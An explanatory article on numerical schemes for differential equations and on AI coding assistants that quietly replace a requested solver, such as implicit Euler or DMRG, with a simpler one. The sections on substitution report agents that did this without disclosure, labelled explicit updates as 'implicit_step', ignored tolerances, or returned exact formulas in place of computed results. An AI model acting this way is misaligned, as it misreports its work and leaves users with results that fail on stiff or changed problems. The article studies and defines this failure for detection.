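# Simple ODE and PDE solvers delivered in place of the requested numerical scheme in AI-written simulation code

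## Numerical schemes and the properties a user asks for

A computer simulation of a physical process usually approximates the solution of a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change. The numerical scheme is the method the program uses to compute that approximation. People who ask a language model for simulation code often name a scheme, such as an implicit integrator or a finite-element method, but the code sometimes uses a simpler one. How much they lose depends on what the requested scheme was meant to do.

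An ordinary differential equation (ODE) has one independent variable, usually time. For example, the temperature T of a cup of coffee cooling in a 20 °C room falls at a rate proportional to the difference between the two temperatures, so T′ = −k(T − 20), where the constant k depends on the cup. If y is this difference and time is measured in units of 1/k, the equation becomes y′ = −y. A partial differential equation (PDE) has more than one independent variable. For example, the temperature u along a thin metal rod depends on position x and time t, and in suitable units it obeys ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x². This means that a point on the rod warms when it is cooler than the average of its close neighbours and cools when it is hotter.

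If the gap starts at 1, the exact solution for the cooling cup is y = e^(−t). Most equations that arise in applications have no such formula. Mirzaei (2023), in *Numerical Solution of ODEs*, a set of lecture notes from Uppsala University, describes a numerical solution as a table of approximate values at a discrete set of points. The program starts with only the initial value and the slope there, which the equation gives, so it fills in the table one row at a time. It uses the slope to estimate the value a short time h later, computes the slope at the new point, and repeats. The steps have to be short because the slope changes between one row and the next.

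### Explicit and implicit Euler

The simplest rule for a step is explicit Euler. Write the equation as y′ = f(y), and let y(n) stand for the computed value after n steps of length h. Then

y(n+1) = y(n) + h f(y(n)).

Everything on the right is already known. Implicit Euler differs in one place, since it takes the slope at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

y(n+1) = y(n) + h f(y(n+1)).

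In implicit Euler, the unknown value appears on both sides of the equation. For y′ = −y with y(0) = 1 and a step size of h = 0.2, explicit Euler gives y₁ = 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 after one step. Implicit Euler gives y₁ = 1 − 0.2y₁, so 1.2y₁ = 1 and y₁ = 0.833. The exact value is e^(−0.2) = 0.819. The explicit result is too low and the implicit result too high by similar amounts, so this example gives no reason to do the extra work that implicit Euler requires.

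The extra work is small here because f is linear and the algebra takes one line. For y′ = −y², the implicit step becomes a quadratic, z + 0.2z² = 1, where z is the new value. For most right-hand sides no closed formula exists, and the program has to search for the root, usually with Newton's method. The method starts from a guess at the solution of g(z) = 0, follows the tangent of g to zero, and repeats from there. With g(z) = z + 0.2z² − 1 and a first guess of 1, the first step gives 0.8571 and the second gives 0.8541, which is correct to four digits.

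A system with a thousand unknowns needs the same procedure, but the slope of g becomes a matrix that contains the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every component of f with respect to every unknown. Each Newton pass solves a linear system with that matrix. An implicit integrator therefore needs a Jacobian (or an approximation to one), a linear solver and a stopping test, while explicit Euler needs one line inside a loop.

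Another way to solve the implicit equation takes less computation. The program puts a guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Mirzaei shows that the guesses are sure to converge only if h is small enough, given how sharply f changes with y. A program that starts from the old value and always stops after two rounds computes y(n) + h f(y(n) + h f(y(n))), which contains no unknown. This formula is an explicit method that is stable only for a limited range of step sizes, even though the programmer started from implicit Euler.

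### Error, order and stability

Local error is the error that one step makes when it starts from the exact value. For the explicit step above, it is 0.019. A Taylor expansion gives it as ½h² times the second derivative of the solution, where h is the step size, so halving h cuts the local error to about a quarter. Global error is the difference between the computed and exact values at the end of the run, after the errors from all the steps have accumulated. Halving h also doubles the number of steps, so the global error of Euler's method falls only by about half, in proportion to h.

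A method has order of accuracy p if its global error shrinks like h to the power p, where h is the step size. Both Euler rules have order 1. Mirzaei checks this for explicit Euler on y′ = −y, run to t = 5. The error is 0.00296 with h = 0.2, 0.00158 with h = 0.1, and 0.000105 with h = 0.00625. The observed order is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive errors as h is halved, and it rises from 0.90 to 0.99 as the step shrinks. The exact value at t = 5 is only 0.0067, so the result with h = 0.2 is wrong by 44 percent. Order describes how quickly the error shrinks as the step size is reduced, so a user who runs only one step size can't learn from it how large the error is.

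Each step adds a new local error and also changes the error it inherits, so the global error is not simply the sum of the local ones. For an equation y′ = λy, explicit Euler multiplies the inherited error by 1 + hλ, called the amplification factor, and then adds the new local error. For y′ = +y, this factor exceeds 1 and old errors grow. With h = 0.2, Mirzaei finds an error of 53 at t = 5, where the true value is about 148. The exact solutions of this equation also move apart, which is not the fault of any scheme.

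Stability matters when the true solution decays and the computed one should decay too. A scheme is stable at a given step size if its amplification factor, the number by which each step multiplies the solution, has absolute value at most 1. For y′ = −y, this factor is 1 − h for explicit Euler and 1/(1 + h) for implicit Euler. Explicit Euler is therefore stable on this equation only up to h = 2, while implicit Euler is stable at every step size. With h = 3, explicit Euler produces 1, −2, 4, −8, and implicit Euler produces 1, 0.25, 0.0625. Implicit Euler is inaccurate at this step size, giving 0.25 after one step when the exact value is about 0.05, but its errors die out.

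The stability limit doesn't matter in a simulation of a cup of coffee, which would use shorter steps anyway. It matters in stiff problems, where stability rather than accuracy forces an explicit method to take very small steps. Explicit Euler converges on such problems as the step size h tends to zero, but at the step size actually used, errors grow if the amplification factor is larger than 1 in magnitude.

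### Runge–Kutta and BDF methods

A Runge–Kutta method gains accuracy by sampling the slope several times within one step. The classical fourth-order version, RK4, takes the slope k₁ = f(y) at the start. It follows k₁ from the start to the middle of the step and takes the slope k₂ there, follows k₂ from the start to the middle to get a better slope k₃, and follows k₃ from the start to the end to get k₄. The new value is y + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄). On the cooling cup with h = 0.2, the four slopes are −1, −0.9, −0.91 and −0.818, and the step gives 0.818733; the exact value is 0.818731. Euler's method does a quarter of the work, but its error on the same step is about seven thousand times larger. RK4's global error falls like h⁴, so halving the step divides the error by about sixteen. RK4 is still explicit, and on y′ = −y it becomes unstable when the step exceeds about 2.8, not much beyond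 Euler's limit of 2.

Backward differentiation formulas (BDF) gain accuracy by reusing values the program has already computed. Each formula fits a polynomial through the last few values and the unknown new one, and the new value is the one that makes the polynomial's slope at the new time match the differential equation. With one old value this is implicit Euler, and with two it is the second-order formula y(n+1) = (4/3)y(n) − (1/3)y(n−1) + (2/3)h f(y(n+1)). On the cooling cup, given exact values at t = 0 and t = 0.2, the second-order formula has an error of 0.0012 at t = 0.4, about a tenth of implicit Euler's error from the same point. Every BDF method is implicit and needs an equation solver at each step, and the higher-order ones need another method to supply their first few values. According to Mirzaei, the formulas of order one to six suit stiff problems, although their stable region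 narrows as the order rises, and those of order seven and above do not.

### Finite differences, finite elements and spectral methods

Solving a PDE also requires a way to represent the solution in space. A common approach, the method of lines, first represents the solution along the rod as a finite list of numbers, each with its own ODE. It then solves the resulting system with a time-stepping rule such as those above. A request can therefore name one scheme for space and another for time, and the code can implement only one of them.

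The finite-difference method lays a grid over the rod and replaces derivatives with differences between values at neighbouring grid points. The usual formula for the second derivative is (u(i+1) − 2u(i) + u(i−1))/Δx², where u(i) is the temperature at point i and Δx is the spacing. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, show that its error is proportional to Δx² if the solution is smooth. For example, the true second derivative of u = sin(πx) at the middle of a rod of length 1 is −9.87. A spacing of 1/4 gives −9.37 and a spacing of 1/8 gives −9.74, so halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. For a first derivative, a one-sided difference is only first-order accurate, while a central difference is second-order accurate (*Neural PDE Solvers with Physics Constraints*, 2025). The method is easy to program on rectangles but awkward on shapes with curved edges.

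The finite-element method divides the domain into small cells, such as triangles on a metal plate, and builds the solution from simple functions on those cells. In the simplest version, each corner point, or node, has a "tent" function that equals 1 at that node and slopes down to 0 at the neighbouring ones. The approximate solution is a weighted sum of tents, where the weights are the temperatures at the nodes. Solving an integral form of the PDE, called the weak form, gives the weights. Triangles can follow an irregular boundary, and Chen and Jiang list this adaptability among the method's main advantages and the work of generating the mesh among its main difficulties. With tents, the error typically shrinks no faster than it does with central differences, so a user who asks for finite elements on a plain rectangle may gain little accuracy, although the method may be the only practical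 choice for a turbine blade.

A spectral method writes the solution as a sum of smooth functions that each span the whole domain, such as sines or Chebyshev polynomials (a family of polynomials well suited to approximation on an interval), and solves for the coefficients. Its accuracy depends on how smooth the solution is. For a function with m continuous derivatives, *Spectral Methods for Numerical Relativity* (2007) gives a Chebyshev error bound that falls like N to the power −m, where N measures the number of terms. If the function has derivatives of every order, the error therefore falls faster than any fixed power of N, and for analytic functions (roughly, those that a Taylor series reproduces near every point) it falls exponentially. For example, the Chebyshev coefficients of e^x on the interval from −1 to 1 are, from the third on, about 0.27, 0.044, 0.0055, 0.00054 and 0.000045, so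 each extra term soon removes more than nine tenths of the remaining error. If the solution has a kink or a jump, the error falls at best as a fixed power of N. According to *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023), spectral methods suit simple domains and lead to small, dense systems of equations, while finite differences and finite elements lead to large systems whose matrices are mostly zeros.

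### From the wording of a request to a property

In working code, the time-stepping scheme can be set in a single line. Kabanov, Rave and Ohlberger (2025), in *Improving Interoperability in Scientific Computing via MaRDI Open Interfaces*, present a common interface to several ODE libraries that lets the user optionally pass an integrator's name as a string and error tolerances as numbers. On their stiff example, one library's default explicit integrator failed with a warning that the problem was probably stiff, and an implicit integrator from another library, chosen by name, solved it.

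A scheme can have one of the properties in this section and lack another. Implicit Euler is stable at any step size on the cooling cup problem but is only first-order accurate. RK4 is fourth-order accurate but has a stability limit. The table gives the usual reason a user asks for each phrase and what the phrase does not guarantee.

| Phrase in the request | Property it is meant to secure | What it leaves open |
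|---|---|---|
| "implicit" | Stability at long steps, so that the user can choose the step for accuracy alone | Accuracy: implicit Euler has order 1 |
| "adaptive" | Error control: the program picks each step so that its estimate of the local error stays within a stated tolerance | The global error, which the tolerance does not directly bound |
| "fourth-order" | Fast gain from refinement: half the step or grid spacing leaves about a sixteenth of the error | Stability, and the size of the error at any one resolution |
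| "finite-element" | A good fit to irregular shapes and their boundary conditions | High order, which depends on the functions used in each cell |
| "spectral" | Very high accuracy from few unknowns | Accuracy where the solution has kinks or jumps |

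## What counts as substituting a solver

A coding assistant (a language model that writes code) can depart from the instructions in the table in several ways. One clear case comes from *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether coding agents, which also run and revise their own code, could reproduce the results of 30 physics papers. One task required the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for chains of interacting quantum particles that keeps only the most important of the chain's possible states. When agents struggled to debug DMRG, they frequently used exact diagonalisation instead, which keeps all the states. Exact diagonalisation can look fine on a very short chain, but in a chain of two-state particles the number of states doubles with every particle, from about a thousand for 10 particles to about a trillion for 40. The agents therefore could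 not reproduce the paper's results.

Qiu and colleagues call this algorithm substitution. For differential equations, an assistant substitutes a solver when three conditions hold:

1. The user asks for a numerical scheme, or for a property such as adaptive steps.
2. The scheme that the code executes lacks a property the user asked for.
3. The assistant does not tell the user.

The requested scheme is the method, or class of methods, in the user's instruction. The delivered scheme is the method the code executes, whatever its comments or function names suggest. Someone who asks for BDF without giving a reason presumably wants stability on stiff problems, the usual reason for choosing it. A substitute may lack a property other than accuracy. For example, exact diagonalisation is at least as accurate as DMRG wherever it can run, but it can't handle long chains.

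The closest published definition is in *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents reproducing machine-learning papers. It defines "methodological hallucination" as a silent violation of a constraint fixed in advance, where the code still runs but the experiment no longer tests what it should. The study found silent changes to the protocol in six of 30 runs, and in five the core method or the comparison it needed was missing. For example, one agent trained a text-summarising model from scratch because the pretrained version failed to download. The definition also covers changes to datasets and training budgets, but only when they undermine the science. Solver substitution covers only changes to the solver, including harmless ones.

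### Bugs, disclosed simplifications and free choices

Code can use the right method and still be wrong. In another physics task, an agent left a factor of i out of one part of a calculation, and every entry of the output became "not a number". This is an ordinary bug rather than a substitution, because the code uses the requested method and one correction fixes it.

Some bugs remove a property of the requested scheme. An RK4 routine that takes its fourth slope at the middle of the step rather than the end has order 1 instead of 4. This is still best called a bug, because changing one number restores RK4. If the routine contains explicit Euler instead, someone has to write the missing method.

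A program with either fault can still run without an error. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent may submit a finite-element function once its latest test run ends without an error, and a separate benchmark then evaluates the function. The error-free run alone can't show that the function is correct or which method it uses.

A disclosed simplification does not meet the third condition. Suppose the assistant writes, "I used explicit Euler because the implicit version needs a Jacobian, so keep the step below 0.04." It has not followed the instruction, but the user can shorten the step, insist on the implicit version or decide that the change doesn't matter.

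If a user asks only for a simulation of a cooling cup, explicit Euler may be a poor choice, but it isn't a substitution, because the user didn't request a method. In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) gave an agent 128 PDE tasks under three sets of guidance. Two sets fixed the difference formula, the time integrator and the grid refinement, and the other left those choices to the agent. The same program could be a substitution under the first two sets and a free choice under the other. A tally of methods in AI-written code therefore can't measure substitution unless it also records what the users asked for.

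### Hard cases

**A function named implicit_step that contains an explicit update is a substitution.** If the function returns y + h f(y), the delivered scheme is explicit Euler, and the name makes things worse by suggesting otherwise. Qiu and colleagues saw the same thing in the DMRG task, where a stage labelled as a "finite sweep" only repeated the warm-up before it. One large step on the cooling cup can expose the swap, since only explicit Euler turns the value negative. An implicit step solved by only two rounds of fixed-point iteration also counts as substitution, since it is an explicit formula. For longer programs, it helps to run the code as well as read it. In the *Solver to System* (2026) test, models first identify a PDE program's numerical method by reading, then run or modify the program and correct their answers.

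**The code accepts a tolerance and never uses it.** Suppose a user asks for adaptive steps with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and the code passes that number to a solver that takes fixed steps. This is substitution, because nothing in the program controls the error. If the outputs at tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸ agree to the last digit, the tolerance probably has no effect. If the user never asked for error control, the unused argument is misleading but isn't substitution.

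**The user asked for BDF and got another implicit stiff solver.** Radau, for example, is an implicit Runge–Kutta method that also suits stiff problems. Switching to it is not substitution, because a user who wanted BDF for its stability still gets that stability, but the assistant should mention the change. It is substitution if the user gave a reason for wanting BDF itself, such as repeating a published calculation that used it. The same reasoning applies where finite elements and finite differences give the same matrix, as they can on a simple grid.

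**The comment "simplified for demonstration" appears in the code but not in the summary.** Whether this counts as telling the user depends on whether users are likely to see it. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites observational studies in which programmers accepted generated code without verifying or understanding it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI assistance, their median score on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. The drop is modest, and many users would notice a comment in a 30-line script. In a project with thousands of lines, the assistant has to state the change in its summary to inform the user.

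The wording is a bigger problem than the location. "Simplified for demonstration" doesn't tell the user that the implicit step is gone, so it would be inadequate in the summary too. In a short script, it would be enough to put a comment such as "explicit Euler, not the implicit method you asked for" next to the relevant line.

**The integrator is right but the equations were simplified.** This is a different fault from substituting a solver, though it can do more damage. In a nuclear-structure task, one of Qiu and colleagues' agents replaced a set of coupled equations with a single-particle equation in a fixed potential. The total binding energies and radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. Linghu and Wang describe a similar case from *ALL-FEM* (Deotale, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026). The task required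 plane stress, the usual model for a thin plate, but the program used plane strain, the usual model for a long body that can't stretch along its length. The plotted result looked the same as the reference, and only a comparison of the two programs revealed the change.

The two faults are worth distinguishing because a finer resolution reduces the error from only one of them. Shorter steps still bring the answer closer to the correct one if explicit Euler replaces implicit Euler on the cooling cup. But if the code leaves out the 20 °C room and lets the coffee cool towards 0 °C, they only give a more precise solution of the wrong equation.

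**The agent tried the requested method, which failed, then switched methods and recorded the change.** Some responses to a failure stay within the request. Yu and colleagues give the example of a program that runs out of memory while training on images. Their system lets the agent process fewer images at a time but not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, because the image size is part of the experiment. Similarly, if Newton's method fails during a BDF step, the agent can shorten the step or improve the Jacobian and still deliver BDF. Switching to explicit Euler counts as substitution unless the user is told.

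An agent can record the substitution in a changelog, like the one Anthropic's agent kept while writing a cosmology solver, but the summary should point to it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, warns that an agent can modify a script in an early step of a project without alerting the researcher, leaving later results out of date. He recommends a timestamped log of every file change and tests that enforce a project's design rules even when the output is correct. If a project requires an implicit solver, a switch to another kind could fail such a test even if the agent fully disclosed it.

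### The objection that only the answer matters

Many users would say they want the answer and don't care how the program gets it. This argument has three premises: people use a numerical scheme only as a means of learning how something behaves, an answer is good if it is accurate enough for the user's purpose, and the user can judge its accuracy by comparing it with a known result, without knowing which method produced it. If all three are true, an assistant that gets an accurate answer from a simpler method has done its job, perhaps with code that is easier to read.

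The first premise is right for most users. Exceptions include a student comparing two integrators and a researcher whose paper would misstate which solver was used. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) goes further and argues that scientific code is "not merely a means to an end", because it often embodies decisions about method. But a user can accept that and still care mainly about the numerical results.

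The second premise leaves open which runs have to be accurate. For y′ = −ky with k = 1, y(0) = 1 and a step of 0.1, explicit Euler gives 0.349 at t = 1 and implicit Euler gives 0.386. The exact value is 0.368, so the two methods are about equally accurate. If the user then changes k to 50 and keeps the step, the exact solution at t = 1 is practically zero and implicit Euler gives about 0.00000002. Explicit Euler multiplies the value by −4 at every step and gives 1,048,576. A user who expected to vary k had good reason to ask for an implicit method, and the run with k = 1 would not have shown that the code used an explicit one instead.

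The third premise often fails because there is no known result to compare with. Users then have to rely partly on what mathematicians have proved about the scheme. The Lax–Richtmyer theorem, for example, covers linear problems whose solutions depend continuously on the data. For these problems, a scheme that approximates the equation correctly converges to the true solution exactly when it is stable. Such results apply only if the code runs the scheme they were proved for.

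*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) states that typical users lack the expertise to apply this theory. In its 134 test cases, an agent that applied such checks automatically cut silent failures from 42 percent to 1.5 percent. Those failures had many causes besides substitution, so the figures show that checking the mathematics behind a program is useful, but they don't measure the harm done by changing the solver.

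In Linghu and Wang's main experiment, some programs gave accurate answers that did not come from the requested solver. Their guide prescribed a finite-difference solver, and 1,162 of 1,450 runs passed the accuracy and other checks. In 125 of the passing runs, the program returned the exact solution instead of a numerical one. Five of these ran a solver and then discarded its result. These 125 programs were the most accurate in the experiment, with errors below 10⁻¹⁴. They worked because the researchers had chosen each solution first and computed the rest of the problem from it, so the agent could work backwards to the formula. A user with a real problem usually has no such formula.

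The figure of 125 runs does not measure substitution as defined here, because the prompt did not forbid recovering the exact solution, and Linghu and Wang classified how each program computed its result, not what the agent told the user. They also accepted any genuine numerical solver, even one that departed from the prescribed difference formula or integrator, so some of the other passing runs may contain substitutions.

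Their tests on changed data give some support to each side. Among 90 programs that were too tangled to classify by reading, 28 solved the original problem only by relying on one of its special features, such as one component of the solution always being half the other. These 28 programs had relative errors below 0.002 on the original problems and between 0.08 and 1.1 after the data changed. But on a separate set of tasks with no known formula, all 30 programs that passed the original tasks in two families of equations also passed every changed version. Success on one case often carries over to others, but the user can't tell from that case alone whether it will.

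The objection is right about some requests. If the problem is not stiff and the user wants a rough, disposable plot, explicit Euler with a short step is fine. For the cooling cup, a step of 0.01 gives 0.366 at t = 1 instead of 0.368, which would barely show on a graph. Replacing an implicit method without saying so is still substitution in such cases, but the user loses almost nothing. But the assistant may not know that the plot is disposable, and mentioning the change in one sentence lets the user decide whether it is acceptable.

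### Why intent is not part of the definition

The three conditions don't require the assistant to have intended to deceive. Anyone can check them using the request, the code and the assistant's messages, but those materials rarely show why the assistant acted as it did. Yu and colleagues call the shortcuts they found deceptive, but they detected unreported changes, not intent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the invented data in their tests appeared because agents gradually drifted away from their instructions over a long run of writing and debugging, even though those instructions explicitly banned hard-coded results.

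An agent can also go wrong by copying its source too faithfully. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an agent left a term out of a model of tritium trapped in a material because the term was missing from the source paper. The fault was in the equations rather than the solver, but it shows that an omission alone reveals little about why the agent made it.

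The user with k = 50 gets 1,048,576 regardless of the assistant's intent, but intent matters for the remedy. An assistant that loses track of an instruction may only need a reminder, while one that knowingly hides a change may hide it again after the reminder.

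## Explicit Euler where an implicit integrator was requested

Each of the ten steps multiplied the solution by −4, which produced the figure of 1,048,576. Calculating this multiplier for any decay rate gives the longest stable step for explicit Euler.

### The step limit

For the equation y′ = −Ly, where L is a positive decay rate, the exact solution is multiplied by e^(−hL) over a step of length h. Explicit Euler's amplification factor, which was 1 − h for the cooling cup, is now 1 − hL. Implicit Euler solves y(n+1) = y(n) − hL y(n+1). Moving the unknown to the left gives (1 + hL) y(n+1) = y(n), so its factor is 1/(1 + hL). Because the equation is linear, each method multiplies an error already in y(n) by the same factor as the solution.

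The implicit factor lies between 0 and 1 for every positive step. The explicit factor is close to 1 for very short steps, reaching 0 at h = 1/L and −1 at h = 2/L. Between those two step sizes, the computed values change sign at every step but still shrink. Beyond h = 2/L they change sign and grow.

Exceeding the stability limit can produce values that are impossible in the model. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) models a learner's mastery of a set of concepts, each with its own forgetting rate. If the fastest rate is 2 per day, explicit Euler is stable for steps of up to one day. If the program covers a three-day break in one step, explicit Euler multiplies mastery of that concept by 1 − 6 = −5, so 0.8 becomes −4. Implicit Euler gives 0.11, which is higher than the exact value of 0.002 but still a possible level of mastery. The paper derives an implicit scheme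 for such gaps and uses RK4 in its own experiments, where the steps are short and RK4 is far more accurate.

The limit also applies when the solution barely changes. Consider

y′ = −1000(y − cos t) − sin t, with y(0) = 1.

The exact solution is cos t, which takes more than six time units to complete one cycle. The constant 1000 does not affect this solution. It only sets how quickly other solutions return to cos t, so it determines what happens to an error. With L = 1000, explicit Euler needs h below 0.002, so it takes more than 500 steps to reach t = 1.

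With h = 0.1, the first explicit Euler value is 1, because the slope at t = 0 is zero, and the exact value is 0.995. The error of 0.005 is multiplied by 1000 in the next slope, so each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 100 = −99. The second value is 0.49 instead of 0.98, the third is 49, and the tenth is about −4.5 × 10¹⁵.

Implicit Euler with the same step divides each inherited error by 101. It reaches t = 1 in ten steps, with a largest error of 0.000049 on the first step and an error of 0.000028 at the end. Explicit Euler can be more accurate if the step is short enough. With h = 0.0019, it takes 527 steps and its error stays below 0.000002. But a user who was content with an error of 0.00005 doesn't need the extra accuracy, and the short steps were necessary only to stop errors from growing.

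Explicit Euler fails abruptly once the step exceeds the stability limit. Mirzaei ran it on the same equation with 2100 in place of 1000, which puts the limit at 0.000952. At t = 2, a step of 0.00095 gave an error of 4 × 10⁻⁸, and a step of 0.00097 gave an error of about 10²⁶. Below the limit, explicit and implicit Euler can perform almost identically. In *Semi-Discrete in Time Method for Time-Dependent Equations by Random Neural Basis* (2025), they did so on an equation for a quantity carried along by a flow, until the step reached 0.005 and only explicit Euler became unstable.

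### What makes a problem stiff

The cos t problem is stiff because an explicit method needs much shorter steps for stability than for accuracy. *Numerical Methods for Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Weierstrass Institute in Berlin, traces the term to a 1952 paper by Curtiss and Hirschfelder on chemical reactions. Some of the reacting substances reached equilibrium almost at once while others changed slowly, and explicit methods failed. In 1963 Dahlquist attributed the failure to the methods' poor stability. The equations themselves are very stable, since neighbouring solutions converge quickly to the slow one.

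A plot of the solution can't reveal stiffness. Mirzaei gives two systems of two equations with the same exact solution from the same starting point. Disturbances decay at rates of 1 and 3 in the first system, and at rates of 1 and 1000 in the second. Explicit Euler handles the first easily but needs steps below 0.002 for the second. The starting point makes the fast-decaying part of the second solution exactly zero, but truncation and rounding errors reintroduce it at every step.

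The chapter notes that the literature has no single definition of stiffness and offers an approximate test. A problem is stiff if LT is much larger than 1, where T is the length of the run and L bounds how sharply the slope changes with y. For a decaying solution, explicit Euler's steps can be no longer than 2/L, so it needs at least LT/2 of them. In the cos t example, that is at least 500 steps.

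A large decay rate alone is a less reliable sign, because its value depends on the unit of time. A rate of 1000 per hour is only 0.28 per second. *SciML Agents* (2025), which tests whether language models can recognise stiffness, includes a prompt with the rule of thumb that stiff equations typically have eigenvalues far below −1000 and non-stiff ones have eigenvalues above −100. (For y′ = −Ly the eigenvalue is −L, and a system has several.) This rule gives the wrong answer for y′ = y² − y³, a well-known flame model that MathWorks' *Stiffness, ODE23s, ODE15s* (2016) uses to demonstrate stiffness. Once the flame reaches its full size, y = 1, disturbances decay at a rate of only 1. But a flame that starts at y = 0.0001 takes about 10,000 time units to flare up, and if the run continues for another 10,000, explicit Euler needs at least 5,000 steps to cover that second period, when the solution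 no longer changes.

Moving to a higher-order explicit method barely helps. Mirzaei ran RK4 on the cos t equation with a rate of 10,000, up to t = 10. It failed with a step of 0.00028 and worked with 0.00025, which requires 40,000 steps and 160,000 slope evaluations. Implicit Euler covered the same interval in 50 steps with an error of 0.00001. Each implicit step usually takes more computation, but the reduction in steps can far outweigh this. *Why you shouldn't use Euler's method to solve ODEs* gives a difference in running time of more than a factor of 1,000 for stiff problems.

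### The Van der Pol oscillator

Changing one parameter can make a problem stiff. The Van der Pol oscillator obeys

x″ − μ(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0.

This describes a mass on a spring with friction that slows the mass when |x| > 1 and speeds it up when |x| < 1. If the mass starts at rest at x = 2, the friction term is initially 3μx′, so disturbances to the velocity decay at a rate of roughly 3μ. More exactly, the eigenvalues at that point solve λ² + 3μλ + 1 = 0, and the faster decay rate is 2.62 for μ = 1 and very nearly 3000 for μ = 1000.

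| | μ = 1 | μ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest decay rate at x = 2 | 2.62 | 3000 |
| Longest stable explicit Euler step there | 0.76 | 0.00067 |
| Time for one full oscillation | about 6.7 | about 1,600 |
| Steps per oscillation at that limit | about 9 | about 2.4 million |

For μ = 1, nine steps per oscillation would be far too few for an accurate curve, so a sensible user takes shorter steps and never reaches the stability limit. For μ = 1000, stability determines the step size. Explicit Euler with h = 0.01 can produce a good plot for μ = 1, but for μ = 1000 it multiplies velocity errors by about −29 at each of the first few steps.

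MathWorks states that MATLAB's explicit solver ode45 handles the van der Pol oscillator easily at μ = 1 but is "too inefficient to be practical" at μ = 1000. Because ode45 chooses its own step sizes, the user is more likely to see a very long run than a wrong answer. Kabanov and colleagues saw an explicit integrator fail on the same oscillator with μ = 1000, run to t = 3000, with a warning that the problem was probably stiff.

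A user can identify the likely cause and the remedy from the warning. A hand-written Euler loop has no test for stiffness, so the user sees huge values or "not a number" and has to find the reason. An agent that runs the code might shorten the step until the output looks sensible, which would take about 4.5 million steps to reach t = 3000. For two variables, a compiled program can do this in about a second, and the answer may be good enough. But explicit Euler may be too slow for a chemical model with hundreds of substances or a study that repeats the simulation thousands of times.

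### A-stability and L-stability

A method is A-stable if it is stable at every step size on every equation y′ = λy whose exact solution doesn't grow. The number λ may be complex. Its real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives the frequency of oscillation. Implicit Euler is A-stable, but no explicit method is. Explicit Runge–Kutta methods aren't A-stable because each step multiplies y by a polynomial in hλ, where h is the step size, and the magnitude of that polynomial grows without bound as |hλ| increases.

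Some implicit methods are not A-stable either. Mirzaei points to the Adams–Moulton family, which fits a polynomial through recent slopes and the unknown new one. On y′ = −Ly, the third-order member is stable only up to hL = 6, three times the limit of explicit Euler. In the cos t example, it would still need at least 167 steps. An assistant that delivers this method literally meets a request for "an implicit integrator", but the user still can't choose the step size based on accuracy alone.

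BDF methods above order two are also not A-stable, because no A-stable linear multistep method can exceed order two, a theorem of Dahlquist's that Mirzaei cites. From order three to six, BDF methods are stable for all real decay rates but can be unstable for lightly damped oscillations. This instability rarely matters in chemistry, where disturbances mostly decay without oscillating. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the BDF solver CVODE, which varies its order between one and five and can take long stable steps on stiff reactions.

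A-stability ensures that errors don't grow, but they may shrink very slowly. The trapezoidal rule, which is second-order accurate, averages the slopes at the two ends of the step, so its factor on y′ = −Ly is (1 − hL/2)/(1 + hL/2). This is never larger than 1 in size, but it is close to −1 when hL is very large, so errors change sign at every step and hardly shrink. A method is L-stable if it is A-stable and its factor approaches 0 as hL grows, as it does for implicit Euler.

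Mirzaei shows the difference on the cos t equation with a rate of 10,000 and a step of 0.2. If the run starts at y = 1, on the smooth solution, both methods work well, and the trapezoidal rule is about thirty times more accurate. If it starts at 1.5, the exact solution drops to cos t almost at once. Implicit Euler reduces the initial gap of 0.5 to 0.00025 in one step. With the trapezoidal rule, the gap becomes −0.499, then 0.498, and is still 0.45 after 50 steps. Replacing implicit Euler with the trapezoidal rule therefore removes rapid damping that the user may have wanted, even though the trapezoidal rule is A-stable and has a higher order.

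### Implicit formulas solved by fixed-point iteration

Code that uses the implicit Euler formula still has a step-size limit if it solves for the unknown value by fixed-point iteration, which feeds each guess back into the right-hand side. On y′ = −Ly, the guess z becomes y(n) − hLz, so each round multiplies the error in the guess by −hL. The guesses converge only if hL is below 1.

This step-size limit is half that of explicit Euler. In the cos t example with h = 0.1, each round makes the error in the guess 100 times larger. The rounds converge only if h is below 0.001, which means more than 1,000 steps with several rounds in each. The program then does more work than explicit Euler would at its own step-size limit, and the user doesn't get the long steps they asked for.

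Always stopping after two rounds gives an explicit method. For y′ = −Ly, each step of this method multiplies the solution by 1 − hL + (hL)², which exceeds 1 when hL exceeds 1. More rounds add further terms of the same series, and the sum approaches the implicit factor 1/(1 + hL) only if hL is below 1. The table shows the effect of one step on the solution.

| hL | Exact | Explicit Euler | Implicit formula, two rounds | Implicit Euler, solved | Trapezoidal rule |
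|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.4 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −2 | 7 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 100 | about 0 | −99 | 9,901 | 0.0099 | −0.96 |

In the first row, all four methods are close to the exact value. In the last row, the two-round version's error is a hundred times larger than that of plain explicit Euler.

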